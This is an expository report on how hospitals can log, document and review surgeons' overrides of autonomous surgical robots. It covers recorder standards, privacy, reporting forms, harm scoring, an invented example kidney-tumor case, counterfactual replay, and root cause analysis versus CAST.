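Intuitive Surgical built a recorder of this kind, the dVLogger, which attaches to the da Vinci. It captures anonymized video and movement data (Rheinschild, 2018, *‘Black box’ recorder tracks surgical skills in the operating room*). Researchers at Keck Medicine of USC used it to study four basic steps of prostate surgery in 100 procedures. They could tell novices from experts by the time each step took, the distance the instruments and camera traveled, and how often the camera moved. The lead researcher, Andrew Hung, called it a research tool and "not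 a product that's on the market" in Health Data Management's *USC Keck tests data recorder to measure robotic surgery performance*.

The dVLogger suits teleoperation well. The surgeon's hands give the commands, so recording the hands and instruments captures both the command and the result. For a camera that steers itself, the recorder would also need a channel for the path the software chose.

Operating-room recorders capture the people as well as the robot. In a University of Chicago pilot, published as a conference abstract by SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, researchers recorded sound and four video feeds during a live robotic operation. Two camcorders filmed the surgeon's hands, a webcam under the hand rest filmed the foot controls, and the robot's own camera supplied the fourth feed. The researchers later combined the recordings on one screen. Such a recording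 could show a surgeon reaching for a pedal and hesitating, which the robot would not record. But it contains no forces, planned paths or model output, and someone has to synchronize the feeds.

Manufacturers have their own system logs. *Evaluation of Objective Performance Indicators to Measure Skill and Drive Personalized Recommendations*, by Voien, Yee and Jackson of Intuitive, describes measures of a surgeon's performance that software can calculate from system events, instrument usage and motion data. After a complaint, a manufacturer's engineers can search this kind of log for faults on the day of the operation. That would help with the failed position sensor in the camera arm but would reveal little about the slipped retractor, because the robot was working as designed and had no fault to log.

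### Proposals and standards from other fields

The most detailed public proposals come from outside surgery. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft specification for a robot recorder modeled on aircraft flight recorders, which date from 1958 and store more than 1,000 parameters on modern aircraft. Investigators would use the robot version for both accidents and near misses. It would record data from the sensors, the motors and the decision-making software, with the date and time on each record. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder could not affect the robot's behavior.

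The draft has separate fields for the position the software commanded for each motor and the position the motor reached. Another field holds a code for the robot's decision and, if available, a reason, such as turning left because of an obstacle. These are the right fields for recording an override, but the draft makes all of them optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any commanded motion. The draft also has no separate field for a complete planned path.

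The suggested timing is also too slow for surgery. By default, the recorder saves motor positions and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10. A needle moving at 2 mm/s would travel 4 mm between position records, which is two thirds of Kilmer and colleagues' margin. Winfield and colleagues designed the recorder for social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes, and offered it as version 0.1 for comment. No standards body has adopted that draft.

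Self-driving cars have binding rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, and that they require vehicles to carry a data storage system. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month later, while *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (CLEPA, 2026) puts their implementation in late 2026 or early 2027.

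The accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the April 2026 version, covers two kinds of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, including when someone switches the automation on or off, when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, and how it falls back to a safer state. The second is detailed data around triggers such as collisions. Surgical robots could divide their data the same way. According to an earlier GlobalAutoRegs account of the working group's discussions, the main purpose is to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control. The group accepted that others might also use the data to settle liability.

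The 7001 standard from the engineering association IEEE is more general. It defines measurable and testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and IEEE (2021) lists it as active. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for each group of people who need to understand a system, including accident investigators, who need to trace the internal process that led to a malfunction or accident. The project description, IEEE's *ASV WG_P7001*, suggests storing sensor and internal state data securely, much as a flight recorder does. A hospital could use the levels to compare robots before buying one, but it would still need a separate list of surgical data fields.

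ISO/IEC's draft is closer to what a near-miss record needs. It gives a "user override event" as an example of what a log entry can describe, and it lists human oversight among the triggers for logging. It also leaves the choice of events and sampling rates to a risk assessment, so two manufacturers could follow it and produce quite different logs. The draft allows this flexibility because, according to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

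The CEN draft builds on the ISO/IEC draft and supports the EU's AI Act. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This test is weaker than it may appear, because a robot that milled exactly to plan while a ligament slid into the way would pass. Its log could also pass, even if it left out the rest of the path.

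Neither logging standard is final. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the ISO/IEC text was a final draft and the CEN text had gone out for comment. The StandICT standards repository still lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft. CEN plans to publish its own standard at the end of May 2027 and the European edition of the ISO/IEC standard two weeks later.

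### How a log can fail

**Clocks drift apart.** A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or 12 seconds a week. If the robot's clock ran this fast and the room camera's was accurate, after a week the video would show the surgeon pressing stop 12 seconds before the robot logged the command. A reviewer could conclude that the robot had failed to respond. Winfield and colleagues' recorder guards against this mistake by storing the robot's time beside its own. Staff can also compare all the clocks at the start of each operation and record the differences.

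Log entries can contain mistakes even when the clock is accurate. In the sample log that accompanies Winfield and colleagues' draft, the commands to halt and restart a robot carry the same time, although the restart's position in the sequence puts it 11 to 13 seconds later. This is presumably a copying error, but a reader can spot it only because the records are in order, which is a good reason to number entries as well as timestamp them.

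**The model's state is missing.** A version number may not identify the software that made the decision. Kilmer and colleagues trained two networks for each of the four patients' kidneys, one for the first incision and another for the deeper cuts. The log has to record which network was used and its inputs. Before the first cut, the supervisor clicks on the kidney in the camera image, and the software reuses that point to separate the kidney from the background in every later image. When the separation fails, which was the usual reason for a rejected plan, engineers need the click, the image and the resulting outline to reproduce the error. The manufacturer also has to keep the old version of the model, or an update could make the event impossible to replay.

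Winfield and colleagues' recorder overwrites its oldest records when its memory is full. That is sensible for a robot in use, but it can erase the record of a near miss before anyone asks about it, so a trigger should lock the relevant records or copy them elsewhere. ISO/IEC's draft requires manufacturers to document how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft would have manufacturers keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. For a cut into a tumor, that means at least until the pathologist's result, and possibly for years if the cancer returns.

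**Someone alters the log.** A checksum is a short number that software computes from a record, and it changes if the record does. Winfield and colleagues specify a non-cryptographic checksum for each record, which is good at detecting accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately edits a record can compute a new checksum to match. A digital signature with a key that the editor doesn't have would expose the change, and including each record's checksum in the next record would expose a deletion from the middle of the log. A copy that neither the hospital nor the manufacturer can alter alone would protect against both edits and deletions.

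If only the manufacturer can read the robot's log, the hospital has to rely on a company with an interest in what the log shows. Winfield and colleagues chose plain text with published labels so that anyone could read the basic fields. They also allow up to 99 fields that the manufacturer defines, and the most useful data could end up there in unexplained codes. ISO/IEC's draft requires documentation of the log's data structures and has a section on access for third parties. In its purchase contract, a hospital can also ask for an export in a common format, a description of every field and its units, and free software to view the robot's path over the video. It should test the export before the first operation and before the sale is final, while the manufacturer has more reason to fix any problems.

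### Privacy in video and motion data

Video from inside the abdomen shows little that would identify a patient, but the same camera can film faces when someone takes it out to clean it. The patient's name may also appear in the picture, and room cameras record staff who can't easily leave the frame. Sound is more revealing, since colleagues recognize one another's voices and people say patients' names aloud.

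Leaving out identifying data is the simplest remedy, but it can make the records less useful. The regulation on event data recorders in cars and vans, published on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. Crash researchers can still study speeds and braking without these. But a hospital that removed the date and time could no longer match the robot's log to the room video or to the account of the nurse who was there. It would do better to keep them, replace names with codes, and store the list linking codes to people separately, where few people can read it.

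To protect privacy, software can blank the picture whenever the laparoscope is outside the body, blur faces, cover text on the screen and alter voices. The hospital can delete untriggered video after a short period, limit who may watch the rest and log each viewing. Reviewers should check the altered version before anyone deletes the original, because the changes may hide relevant details, such as a hand reaching for the stop button.

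None of this makes the motion data anonymous in practice. The USC researchers distinguished novices from experts by their movement and timing, without needing to see their faces. A hospital that saves the same data to study overrides could use it to rank its surgeons, and Counsel expects lawyers to use a robot's stored data as a "digital footprint" of what the surgeon did. Surgeons who expect either use have a reason to keep the recorder off when they can. Before recording starts, the hospital should settle in writing who may see the data and for what purpose, and it should keep safety review files separate from staff assessment files.

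## What people must add, with a complete example record

If a surgeon stops the robot 4 mm from a ligament, the robot's log can show the distance but not whether she had seen the ligament. She may have stopped because of the ligament, or because the anesthetist reported falling blood pressure. Only people can supply what the supervisor saw, expected and feared, what the rest of the team was doing, and how the patient did afterward.

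People also notice events that set off no trigger. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share in operating rooms may be quite different, but the invented case of the unseen instrument would be an incident reported by a person.

### Questions for the supervisor and the team

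| Field | Question to ask | What the answer helps a reviewer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | What did you see, hear or feel first? | Whether the warning came from the screen, the tissue or a colleague |
| Reason | What did you expect to happen next, and what should the robot have done instead? | Whether the supervisor objected to the plan or to how the robot carried it out |
| Perceived urgency | How long did you think you had? | How the supervisor's sense of the margin compares with the measured one |
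| Workload and distractions | What else were you and the team doing? | Why noticing took as long as it did |
| Training on this function | When did you train on it, and how often have you used it? | Whether inexperience explains an early or late takeover |
| Patient factors | Was anything unusual about the anatomy or the patient's condition? | Whether the problem is likely to recur with other patients |
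| Immediate consequence | What happened to the patient and the operation in the next few minutes? | Whether the event looks like a near miss or an adverse event |
| Later outcome | What did the pathologist, the scans and the follow-up visits find? | Whether the first judgment about harm still holds |

The second half of the "reason" question adapts an idea from *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to review failures of clinical AI. Its form for frontline staff has a field for the "expected safe output", meaning what the software should have produced. For a robot, that is what the supervisor wanted it to do, such as pause and take a new image. That answer is more useful to an engineer than a complaint that the robot went the wrong way.

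Mui and colleagues leave model versions and audit logs to investigators, which makes sense because a surgeon shouldn't have to find out which network was running. But their 12 staff fields include supporting literature, and a surgeon who has to look up a guideline first may well delay filing. That field would fit better in the investigators' part. Two reviewers applied the framework's categories to five illustrative medication cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This suggests the categories are clear for tidy cases, but nobody filled out the form under time pressure.

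The FDA's *Human Factors* page says that people who report adverse events often omit details that would help explain what happened. In its example of a good description, a nurse changing the concentration of a drug in an infusion pump misunderstood the default settings and accepted the wrong value, and the patient received three times the intended dose. The nurse's misunderstanding is the most useful detail, because a pump's log would probably contain only the value she accepted.

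### Reason codes and free text

A reason code is an answer the supervisor picks from a fixed list. Software can count codes across hundreds of operations, while free text takes much longer to analyze. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) uses both in its Common Formats, a set of standard fields hospitals can use to report safety events voluntarily. AHRQ (2024) explains that structured fields allow sorting and trend analysis, while narratives supply the details a hospital needs to understand a single event.

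Codes can be badly wrong. *Health Information Technology Adverse Event Reporting* (Mardon, Olinger and colleagues, 2014) compared codes with narratives in a US database. The narratives supported the code in only 1,559 (69%) of the 2,260 reports coded as involving health IT. The researchers also estimated that about a quarter of the reports that did involve health IT had been coded as unrelated to it, but this estimate rests on six misclassified reports in a sample of 500.

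The narratives had gaps too. Some were a single sentence long, and people who described a colleague's wrong entry may not have suspected that the software contributed. A surgeon who blames herself for misreading the screen might likewise not mention that it was confusing.

Codes can leave out much of what happened. *An analysis of near misses identified by anesthesia providers* (Lipshutz, Caldwell and colleagues, 2015) includes a report in which carts blocked a hallway while staff were moving a patient who needed a lot of oxygen. The patient's oxygen level fell, then recovered. The reporter ticked "faulty design" and "equipment malfunction". Someone who saw only those codes would look for a broken machine and would not learn that carts had blocked the hallway.

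A short list of codes for overrides could contain these seven:

- anatomy moved or looked wrong
- planned path looked wrong
- robot did not follow its plan
- view lost
- patient or team needed attention
- preference or routine task
- not sure

These codes record what the supervisor believed. "Necessary" and "mistaken" are not on the list because a reviewer has to decide later whether the override was either one. "Not sure" is there so that supervisors don't have to guess. The list also needs an "other" option with a text box, and the hospital should track how often staff use it. In AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbook 2023* (2023), 81.4% of the reports with a known contributing factor listed that factor as "other", which makes the field nearly useless for finding patterns.

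### When to collect each part

**During the operation**, one touch on a marker is enough to record whether someone was concerned or the interruption was routine, because the log already has the time of the override. A nurse can press the marker when the patient is safe, so the surgeon doesn't have to stop working. The marker should also work when nobody has taken over, so that staff can flag moments when someone should have.

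**On the same day**, the supervisor picks a reason code and, if the event was serious, answers the questions above in a few sentences. Anyone else closely involved should write a separate account before the team discusses the event.

**After the operation**, safety staff add the outcome from the patient's record. For a tumor operation, they need at least the pathologist's result and the findings from the first follow-up visit. Safety staff should do this because the surgeon may have little reason to reopen a file on an event that seemed to end well.

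Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar sequence in the European Commission's template for AI incidents, in which the first report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definitive root cause. They also mention labeling each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would suit a supervisor's guess at how close the needle was, and would distinguish an unknown value from a skipped field.

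### How memory and hindsight change an account

People partly rebuild a memory when they recall it, and can fill gaps with things they learned later. A surgeon who hears the assistant say that the retractor slipped may come to remember seeing it slip. Memory of the cue is especially prone to this kind of error because the cue may have lasted less than a second.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning how something turned out, to think it was more predictable than it was. A surgeon who stopped the robot may remember being certain of the danger if the pathologist finds tumor at the cut surface, or remember acting on a whim if the margin is clean. Her record could then make the same override look necessary or precautionary, depending on the pathology result.

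A patient's outcome can affect how staff answer a question about harm. In AHRQ's data, staff reported "no harm" for 19,664 of 81,427 pressure ulcers (24%), although a pressure ulcer is itself an injury. The agency thinks they misread a question about the harm that remained after treatment, and answered "no harm" because the patient had recovered. This is evidence of a misunderstood question more than of a memory problem, but a near-miss form could easily cause the same confusion. The form should ask separately whether the patient was injured at any point and whether any harm remained.

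The supervisor should write her first account before watching the video, seeing a replay or learning the pathologist's result. The log already has the times and distances, so she doesn't need the video to help her remember the sequence. The log doesn't include what she believed when she acted, and if she watches the video first, she may report what the camera recorded instead. She can watch it afterward and add a dated comment, as long as the software keeps the original account.

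### What three existing forms can and cannot capture

The anesthesia department at the University of California, San Francisco, started an anonymous online system for reporting near misses on January 1, 2009. Staff select the hospital, the location and whether the event happened during the day or on a night or weekend. They describe the event in their own words and tick one or more of 33 possible causes. Lipshutz and colleagues could not check those causes afterward because the reports identified neither the reporter nor the patient. The department had kept the form short to save time, so the researchers also did not know the reporter's role or the patient's age and other illnesses.

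With anonymous reports about a robot, the biggest loss would be the link to the machine data. Nobody could match "daytime, operating room" to a stop signal that lasted a fraction of a second. An event number would restore the link, but readers could then use the log to identify who was operating. Confidential reporting is a workable compromise. In a Dutch hospital's system, a committee can investigate a report and talk to the staff involved, and the software anonymizes the information when the committee closes the case (Heideveld-Chevalking, Calsbeek and colleagues (2014), *The impact of a standardized incident reporting system in the perioperative setting*). A tumor case might have to stay open, or keep a protected link to the patient, until the later outcome is known.

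The Common Formats are used on a much larger scale. The US network that pools these reports held 3,766,017 events by the end of 2025, according to AHRQ's *Generic Dashboard*, although the reports are voluntary and are not a representative sample. AHRQ's *Dashboard Information* page also defines a near miss more narrowly, as an event that did not reach a patient, and counts any exposure to harm as reaching the patient. By that definition, rejecting a bad plan is a near miss, but stopping a needle already cutting toward a tumor would seem to be a "no-harm incident". A hospital that wants to submit its overrides should therefore record whether the motion had begun.

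One field worth borrowing records what stopped a near miss from reaching the patient. Its answers distinguish a built-in safeguard from a staff member's spontaneous action, which for a robot could mean an automatic brake or an alert supervisor. The answer was "unknown" in 75.6% of the near misses that AHRQ analyzed, but a robot's log could often fill in this field automatically.

The formats are less suited to recording a correct override of a working machine. AHRQ's *Device or Medical/Surgical Supply Dashboard* sorts device problems into defect, failure and user error. None of these categories covers a case where a surgeon stops a cutter because a ligament has slid into its path.

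*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a framework designed for AI by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It has 29 criteria. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date and the system's name and version are optional. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster", and a near miss would normally be a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

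The framework has a category for mistaken overrides. In one example, a self-driving car starts to change lanes because it has detected a collision, but the driver doesn't know this and stops it. Perset and colleagues class this as user error. The framework has no matching category for a driver who correctly prevents a bad lane change. A submitter could describe this in the text, but a search by category would find mistaken overrides much more easily than correct ones.

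| Form | Fields worth borrowing | What an override record needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia system | Free text alongside a list of causes | Exact time, link to the robot's log, function in use, reporter's role, patient factors, later outcome |
| Common Formats | What stopped the event, contributing factors, harm remaining after treatment | A category for correct overrides, and patient details and potential harm for near misses |
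| OECD framework | The AI's relation to the event, its version, severity that includes hazards | A category for correct overrides, exact time, function in use, workload, later outcome |

None of the three appears to have a dedicated field for the robot's intended path, the supervisor's cue or how urgent the situation seemed.

### Actual harm and potential harm

Every near miss scores zero for actual harm by definition, but a score for potential harm can distinguish a drifting camera from a cutter that nearly went through a ligament. Potential harm is the worst harm the event could plausibly have caused, whether through the robot's motion or the takeover.

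"Plausibly" has to exclude remote possibilities, or every event with a bone cutter would count as potentially fatal. Heideveld-Chevalking and colleagues report that staff at the Dutch hospital managed to make such distinctions, rating only 233 of 1,263 near misses (18%) as potentially harmful. In the one potentially catastrophic event, the headrest of an operating table came loose, and the anesthesiologist steadied the patient's head in time. The remaining 1,030 events would not meet this report's definition of a near miss, since staff thought they could not have caused harm.

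The Dutch grid combines the consequences for the patient with the estimated risk of recurrence. A harmless event that will probably happen again within days ranks as medium risk, while one that causes minor harm at most once a year ranks as low. This may suit a committee deciding what to fix, but a surgeon who has seen a single override would struggle to estimate how often it will recur. The grid below therefore scores only harm: 0 for none, 1 for minor harm, 2 for temporary harm that needs treatment, and 3 for permanent harm or death.

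| Actual harm | Potential 0 | Potential 1 | Potential 2 | Potential 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0/0: not a near miss, minimum set | 0/1: near miss, minimum set | 0/2: near miss, fuller set | 0/3: near miss, fuller set |
| **1** | – | 1/1: adverse event, fuller set | 1/2: adverse event, fuller set | 1/3: adverse event, fuller set |
| **2** | – | – | 2/2: adverse event, fuller set | 2/3: adverse event, fuller set |
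| **3** | – | – | – | 3/3: adverse event, fuller set |

The dashes mark combinations that are impossible because the actual harm would exceed the potential harm. Stopping to clean the lens scores 0/0. The slipped retractor scores 0/3 if the cut could have left the knee permanently unstable. The two numbers should stay separate, because adding them would give 0/2 and 1/1 the same total.

The supervisor first estimates the potential harm on the day of the override, and a reviewer may change that score. The Dutch committee can also revise scores after its analysis, because potential harm is hard to judge at the time of reporting. Keeping both scores would show whether supervisors tend to overestimate or underestimate it.

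### A minimum set for every override

People who design reporting forms expect long ones to reduce reporting. The San Francisco department limited its fields for this reason, and AHRQ made Version 2.0 of the Common Formats smaller to reduce the burden. Neither measured how many more reports a shorter form brings in. Long forms also come back incomplete. In one of the two databases that Mardon and colleagues studied, only 4% of reports had an answer to the questions about health IT, probably in part because many hospitals had not made those fields readily available.

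In the operation that Kilmer and colleagues describe, the supervisor rejected eight plans. A 10-minute form for each rejection would have taken 80 minutes in all, whereas a marker and a reason code that took 5 seconds per rejection would have taken 40 seconds.

The solution is to ask for a few fields every time and the rest only when the event was serious. In 2004, the National Academies called for US safety reports to include a standardized minimum set of data, a free-text narrative, and the factors that helped staff recover from a near miss. According to a University of California summary (2019), version 2.0 of the Common Formats has a core set of data that goes to the national database, and hospitals can collect more for local use.

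The robot can fill in most of the minimum set for an override. The supervisor adds a reason code and two harm scores, which the software can default to 0/0 if the override is marked as routine. A score of 0/2 or higher, or any actual harm, opens the fuller set. A later complication should also open it, even if everyone thought the override was routine at the time.

### An example record

The following record is invented, including the robot, patient and staff. The robot cuts at 2 mm/s and aims for a 6 mm margin, as Kilmer and colleagues' system does. "M" marks the minimum fields for every override, and "F" marks the additional fields for serious ones.

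| Part | Field | Entry | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Event number and time | 0417, stop signal at 10:42:09.4 | M |
| Machine | Function and version | Autonomous surface cutting, version 3.2, first-incision network | M |
| Machine | Who held control | Robot until standstill at 10:42:09.6, supervisor from 10:42:15.2 | M |
| Machine | Intended path | 18.0 mm cut, 6 mm from the tumor, with 8.9 mm still to go | M |
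| Machine | Actual motion | 9.1 mm cut, including 0.3 mm after the stop signal, no departure from the plan | F |
| Machine | Model's output | Tumor 6.1 mm from the needle, confidence 94%, last image at 10:41:38 | F |
| Machine | Force, current and alarms | Force normal, no alarms, cutting current off 1.3 seconds after standstill | F |
| Machine | Video | Saved from 10:32 to 10:47 | F |
| Staff | One-touch marker | "Concern", pressed by a nurse at 10:43:02 | M |
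| Staff | Reason code | Anatomy moved or looked wrong | M |
| Staff | Harm, first estimate | 0/3: no injury seen, but a cut into the tumor could have spread cancer cells | M |
| Staff | Time of account | 13:20 the same day, before watching the video | F |
| Staff | Cue | "The tumor rolled toward the needle when the suction tip leaned on the kidney." | F |
| Staff | Expected and wanted | Expected the needle to enter the tumor, wanted the robot to pause and take a new image | F |
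| Staff | Perceived urgency | About a second left, needle 2 to 3 mm from the tumor (both estimated) | F |
| Staff | Workload and distractions | Kidney clamped for 11 minutes, anesthetist had just reported low blood pressure | F |
| Staff | Training on this function | Simulator course two months earlier, sixth operation with the function | F |
| Staff | Patient factors | Tumor on a narrow base, so it moved easily | F |
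| Staff | Assistant's own account | "I was clearing fluid. I didn't know the robot takes no new images during a cut." | F |
| Staff | Immediate consequence | Supervisor withdrew the needle, robot made a new plan and finished, 4-minute delay | F |
| Follow-up | Later outcome | Day 4: no tumor at the cut surface. Day 30: no complications. Scan at 12 months: not yet due | F |
| Reviewer | Class of override | | M |
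| Reviewer | Harm, revised score | | F |
| Reviewer | Result of counterfactual replay | | F |
| Reviewer | Malfunction, yes or no | | F |
| Reviewer | Contributing factors | | F |
| Reviewer | Change needed, person responsible and deadline | | F |

A reviewer who had only the machine data might well call this override mistaken, because the robot was on its planned path and the software estimated that the tumor was a safe 6.1 mm away. But the supervisor estimated less than half that distance. The software's last image was 31 seconds old when she pressed stop, and the assistant had pushed on the kidney since then, so the tumor may have been 6.1 mm away when the robot took the image and much closer when she stopped the cut. The assistant's account is also the only part of the record that shows a gap in training.

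## How an override is reviewed and turned into a change

The reviewers' fields are still blank in the record of event 0417, the invented override in which a kidney tumor rolled toward the needle. To fill them in, reviewers have to decide whether the needle would have reached the tumor if the surgeon had not stopped it, and why no other safeguard stopped it first. Then someone has to change the robot, or the way people use it, and check that the change worked.

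### Triage, evidence and a single timeline

Triage decides which events get a full review. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) studied 300 Australian investigations of the most serious incidents, and the reports averaged 21.5 pages. No hospital could write that much about every rejected plan. A workable rule is a full review for any actual harm or a potential harm score of 3, a short review by one person for a score of 2, and a count for the rest. Someone should also check a random sample of the overrides marked as routine, because a surgeon who moves the camera for a better view may avoid a hazard without knowing it.

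Before anyone schedules a meeting, safety staff should copy the log and video, keep the needle, and ask the manufacturer to preserve the software version and the patient's model. Written descriptions are a poor substitute for this evidence. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues point out in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) that reviewers often cannot identify all the contributing causes from the free-text reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device problems.

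The reviewers then correct the clocks and combine the log, the video and the staff's accounts into one timeline, noting where each entry comes from. For event 0417, it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:38 | Robot takes its last image | Log |
| 10:42:05.0 | Cut begins | Log |
| 10:42:05.4 | Suction tip touches the kidney | Video |
| 10:42:09.4 | Surgeon presses stop, with the needle an estimated 2 to 3 mm from the tumor | Log, surgeon's account |
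| 10:42:09.6 | Needle comes to a standstill | Log |
| 10:42:10.9 | Cutting current goes off | Log |
| 10:42:15.2 | Surgeon takes control | Log |

The timeline shows that requiring the robot to take a new image whenever the last is more than 20 seconds old would not have helped. The image was 27 seconds old when the cut began, but the suction tip came down 0.4 seconds after the cut started, so a fresh image would have shown the tumor still in its place. The timeline also shows a separate problem, because the stationary needle went on burning tissue for 1.3 seconds.

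### Who takes part

| Participant | Contribution | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon who made the override | What she saw, expected and feared | Wants the override to look justified |
| Nurse or assistant | What the rest of the team was doing | May hesitate to contradict a surgeon, or may have set off the event |
| Hospital engineer | Reads the log and checks the manufacturer's analysis | May have recommended buying the robot |
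| Human-factors specialist | How the display, the workload and the room affected people's actions | May find it hard to criticize the management that pays for the review |
| Manufacturer's engineer | Runs the old software and knows its limits | The company benefits if the finding is "user error" |

The surgeon and the assistant should give evidence but not classify their own override. Someone with no stake in the robot or the operation should chair the review. The manufacturer is the hardest participant to handle because a hospital can rarely run the robot's software without the manufacturer's help. One safeguard is to agree on the inputs and the safety boundary before anyone sees a result.

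Hospitals most often lack the human-factors specialist. Bowditch and colleagues found an average of 3.1 contributing factors per investigation, and they cite research in which human-factors experts found 15 or 16 per aviation incident. Expertise probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because aviation investigators may also have more time. *It's time to step it up*, an article on what healthcare can learn from safety science, also lists a lack of safety expertise and a lack of independence among the practical problems of hospital investigations. England and Norway have permanently staffed national bodies that investigate independently of hospitals, but such a body could not review every rejected plan, so local reviewers will still handle most overrides.

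### Counterfactual replay

A counterfactual replay reconstructs what would have happened had the supervisor not intervened. It goes like this:

1. Engineers load the state of the robot and the anatomy at the moment of the stop signal.
2. They install the software version in use at the time and remove the override. They leave the robot's automatic safeguards on, because a force limit might have stopped the needle anyway.
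3. They let the software continue along its intended path. In event 0417, the needle had 9.2 mm of its cut left when the signal arrived, or 4.6 seconds at 2 mm/s.
4. They repeat the run many times, varying whatever nobody knows exactly, such as how the tissue moved.
5. They report the share of runs in which the needle crossed the safety boundary, in this case the surface of the tumor.

A simplified version needs only arithmetic. The software put the tumor 6.1 mm from the needle, and the video shows the suction tip pressing for 4 seconds before the stop. Call the gap that remained at the stop *g*. The tumor had then moved 6.1 − *g* millimeters in 4 seconds. If it went on rolling at a fraction *f* of that speed for the remaining 4.6 seconds, the needle would have entered it when:

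**f × (6.1 − g) ÷ 4 × 4.6 > g**

The surgeon guessed that 2 to 3 mm remained. A guess under pressure may be wrong, so we assume that all gaps from 1 to 4 mm are equally likely.

| What the tumor does after the stop | Needle enters if the gap was under | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rolling at the same speed | 3.26 mm | 75% |
| Rolls at half the speed | 2.23 mm | 41% |
| Stays where it is | – | 0% |

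At 75% the override was necessary, and at 41% it was only precautionary. The robot's software and intended path are the same in all three rows. Whether the override was necessary depends on how far the tissue would have stretched and whether the assistant would have lifted the suction tip, and the log records neither. Reviewers should therefore report the share under each assumption. Averaging the three rows would give 39%, which looks like a measurement but depends on weighting the rows equally.

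A full simulation replaces the fraction *f* with a model of the tissue. Kilmer and colleagues built one to train their robot, using the finite element method, which divides the kidney into small blocks and computes how each deforms. They generated 10,072 cut and stretched states for each patient's kidney. They tilted the cut by up to 5 degrees and roughened its surface by up to 3 mm, with finer detail of up to 1 mm. Reviewers could vary a replay in much the same way.

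But the researchers simulated only the state of the kidney after a cut, because simulating the cutting of soft material realistically is still a research problem. Their simulator also could not show a needle dragging tissue. They took the material properties from work on hydrogel kidneys, whereas a living kidney bleeds, moves with the patient's breathing, and varies in stiffness from one patient to the next. Halving the rolling speed in the example lowered the share of runs from 75% to 41%, and an error in stiffness could easily have an effect of that size.

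Replay is even harder when the robot responds to camera images. The needle in event 0417 follows a fixed path, but a camera that follows an instrument adjusts its path with each new image, so the simulator must also supply realistic images. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) describes a model that generates the video a surgical robot's camera would show as the robot moves. The researchers used it to test SRT-H, a program that learned part of gallbladder surgery from demonstrations. SRT-H succeeded in 8 of 9 simulated trials and 7 of 9 real ones.

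Those totals are encouraging for comparing two versions of a program, but to review one override, the simulator has to be right about that particular case. With totals of 8 and 7, simulation and reality could have disagreed on as many as three of the nine trials. A single replay also proves little; the researchers ran each simulated trial three times with different random starting values.

Reviewers can test a simulator before relying on it by starting the replay 10 seconds before the stop and comparing it with the log and video up to that point. If the tumor rolled in the video when the suction tip pressed on it but doesn't roll in the simulation, reviewers have no reason to believe what the simulation shows after the stop, and they should record the finding as "could not determine".

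### Root cause analysis and CAST on the same override

Root cause analysis starts from the sequence of events and works backward. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a ten-stage version, which Wong and Pawlicki (2025) describe in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*. Investigators draw an initial flow diagram, list what they don't know, and interview staff. Then they draw a final flow diagram and a cause-and-effect diagram, and write down the actions to take. They must identify a preceding cause for every human error, and they can't count breaking a procedure as a root cause.

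The chain for event 0417 might start with the needle, which came close because the tumor rolled. The tumor rolled because the assistant pressed on the kidney, and the assistant did so because nobody had explained that the robot takes no new images during a cut, perhaps because the hospital's course was only for surgeons. The root cause would then be a gap in training, and the obvious action would be to train the assistants.

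That is true and worth fixing, but fixing it would leave in use a robot that can't detect a moving tumor. A careful team could still find more with this method, since the department's prompts include whether the designers allowed for faults. Wong and Pawlicki call the usual failing "root cause seduction", in which investigators settle on one or a few causes and stop looking.

CAST, short for Causal Analysis Based on Systems Theory, comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. It treats safety as a problem of control. Each person, organization or program that could have kept the hazard in check is a controller, and needs four things: a goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and feedback about what is happening. Investigators draw who controls whom, then ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. For event 0417, with some more invented detail,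 they might find:

| Controller | What it could have done | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Stopped when the tumor moved | Had no feedback, because the robot takes no images during a cut |
| Surgeon | Stopped the needle sooner | The screen showed the old image without its age |
| Assistant | Kept the suction tip off the kidney | Thought the robot was tracking the tumor all the time |
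| Hospital | Trained everyone at the table | The manufacturer's course material was for surgeons only |
| Manufacturer | Designed for other instruments touching the kidney | Tested on models that don't bleed, so nobody needed suction |

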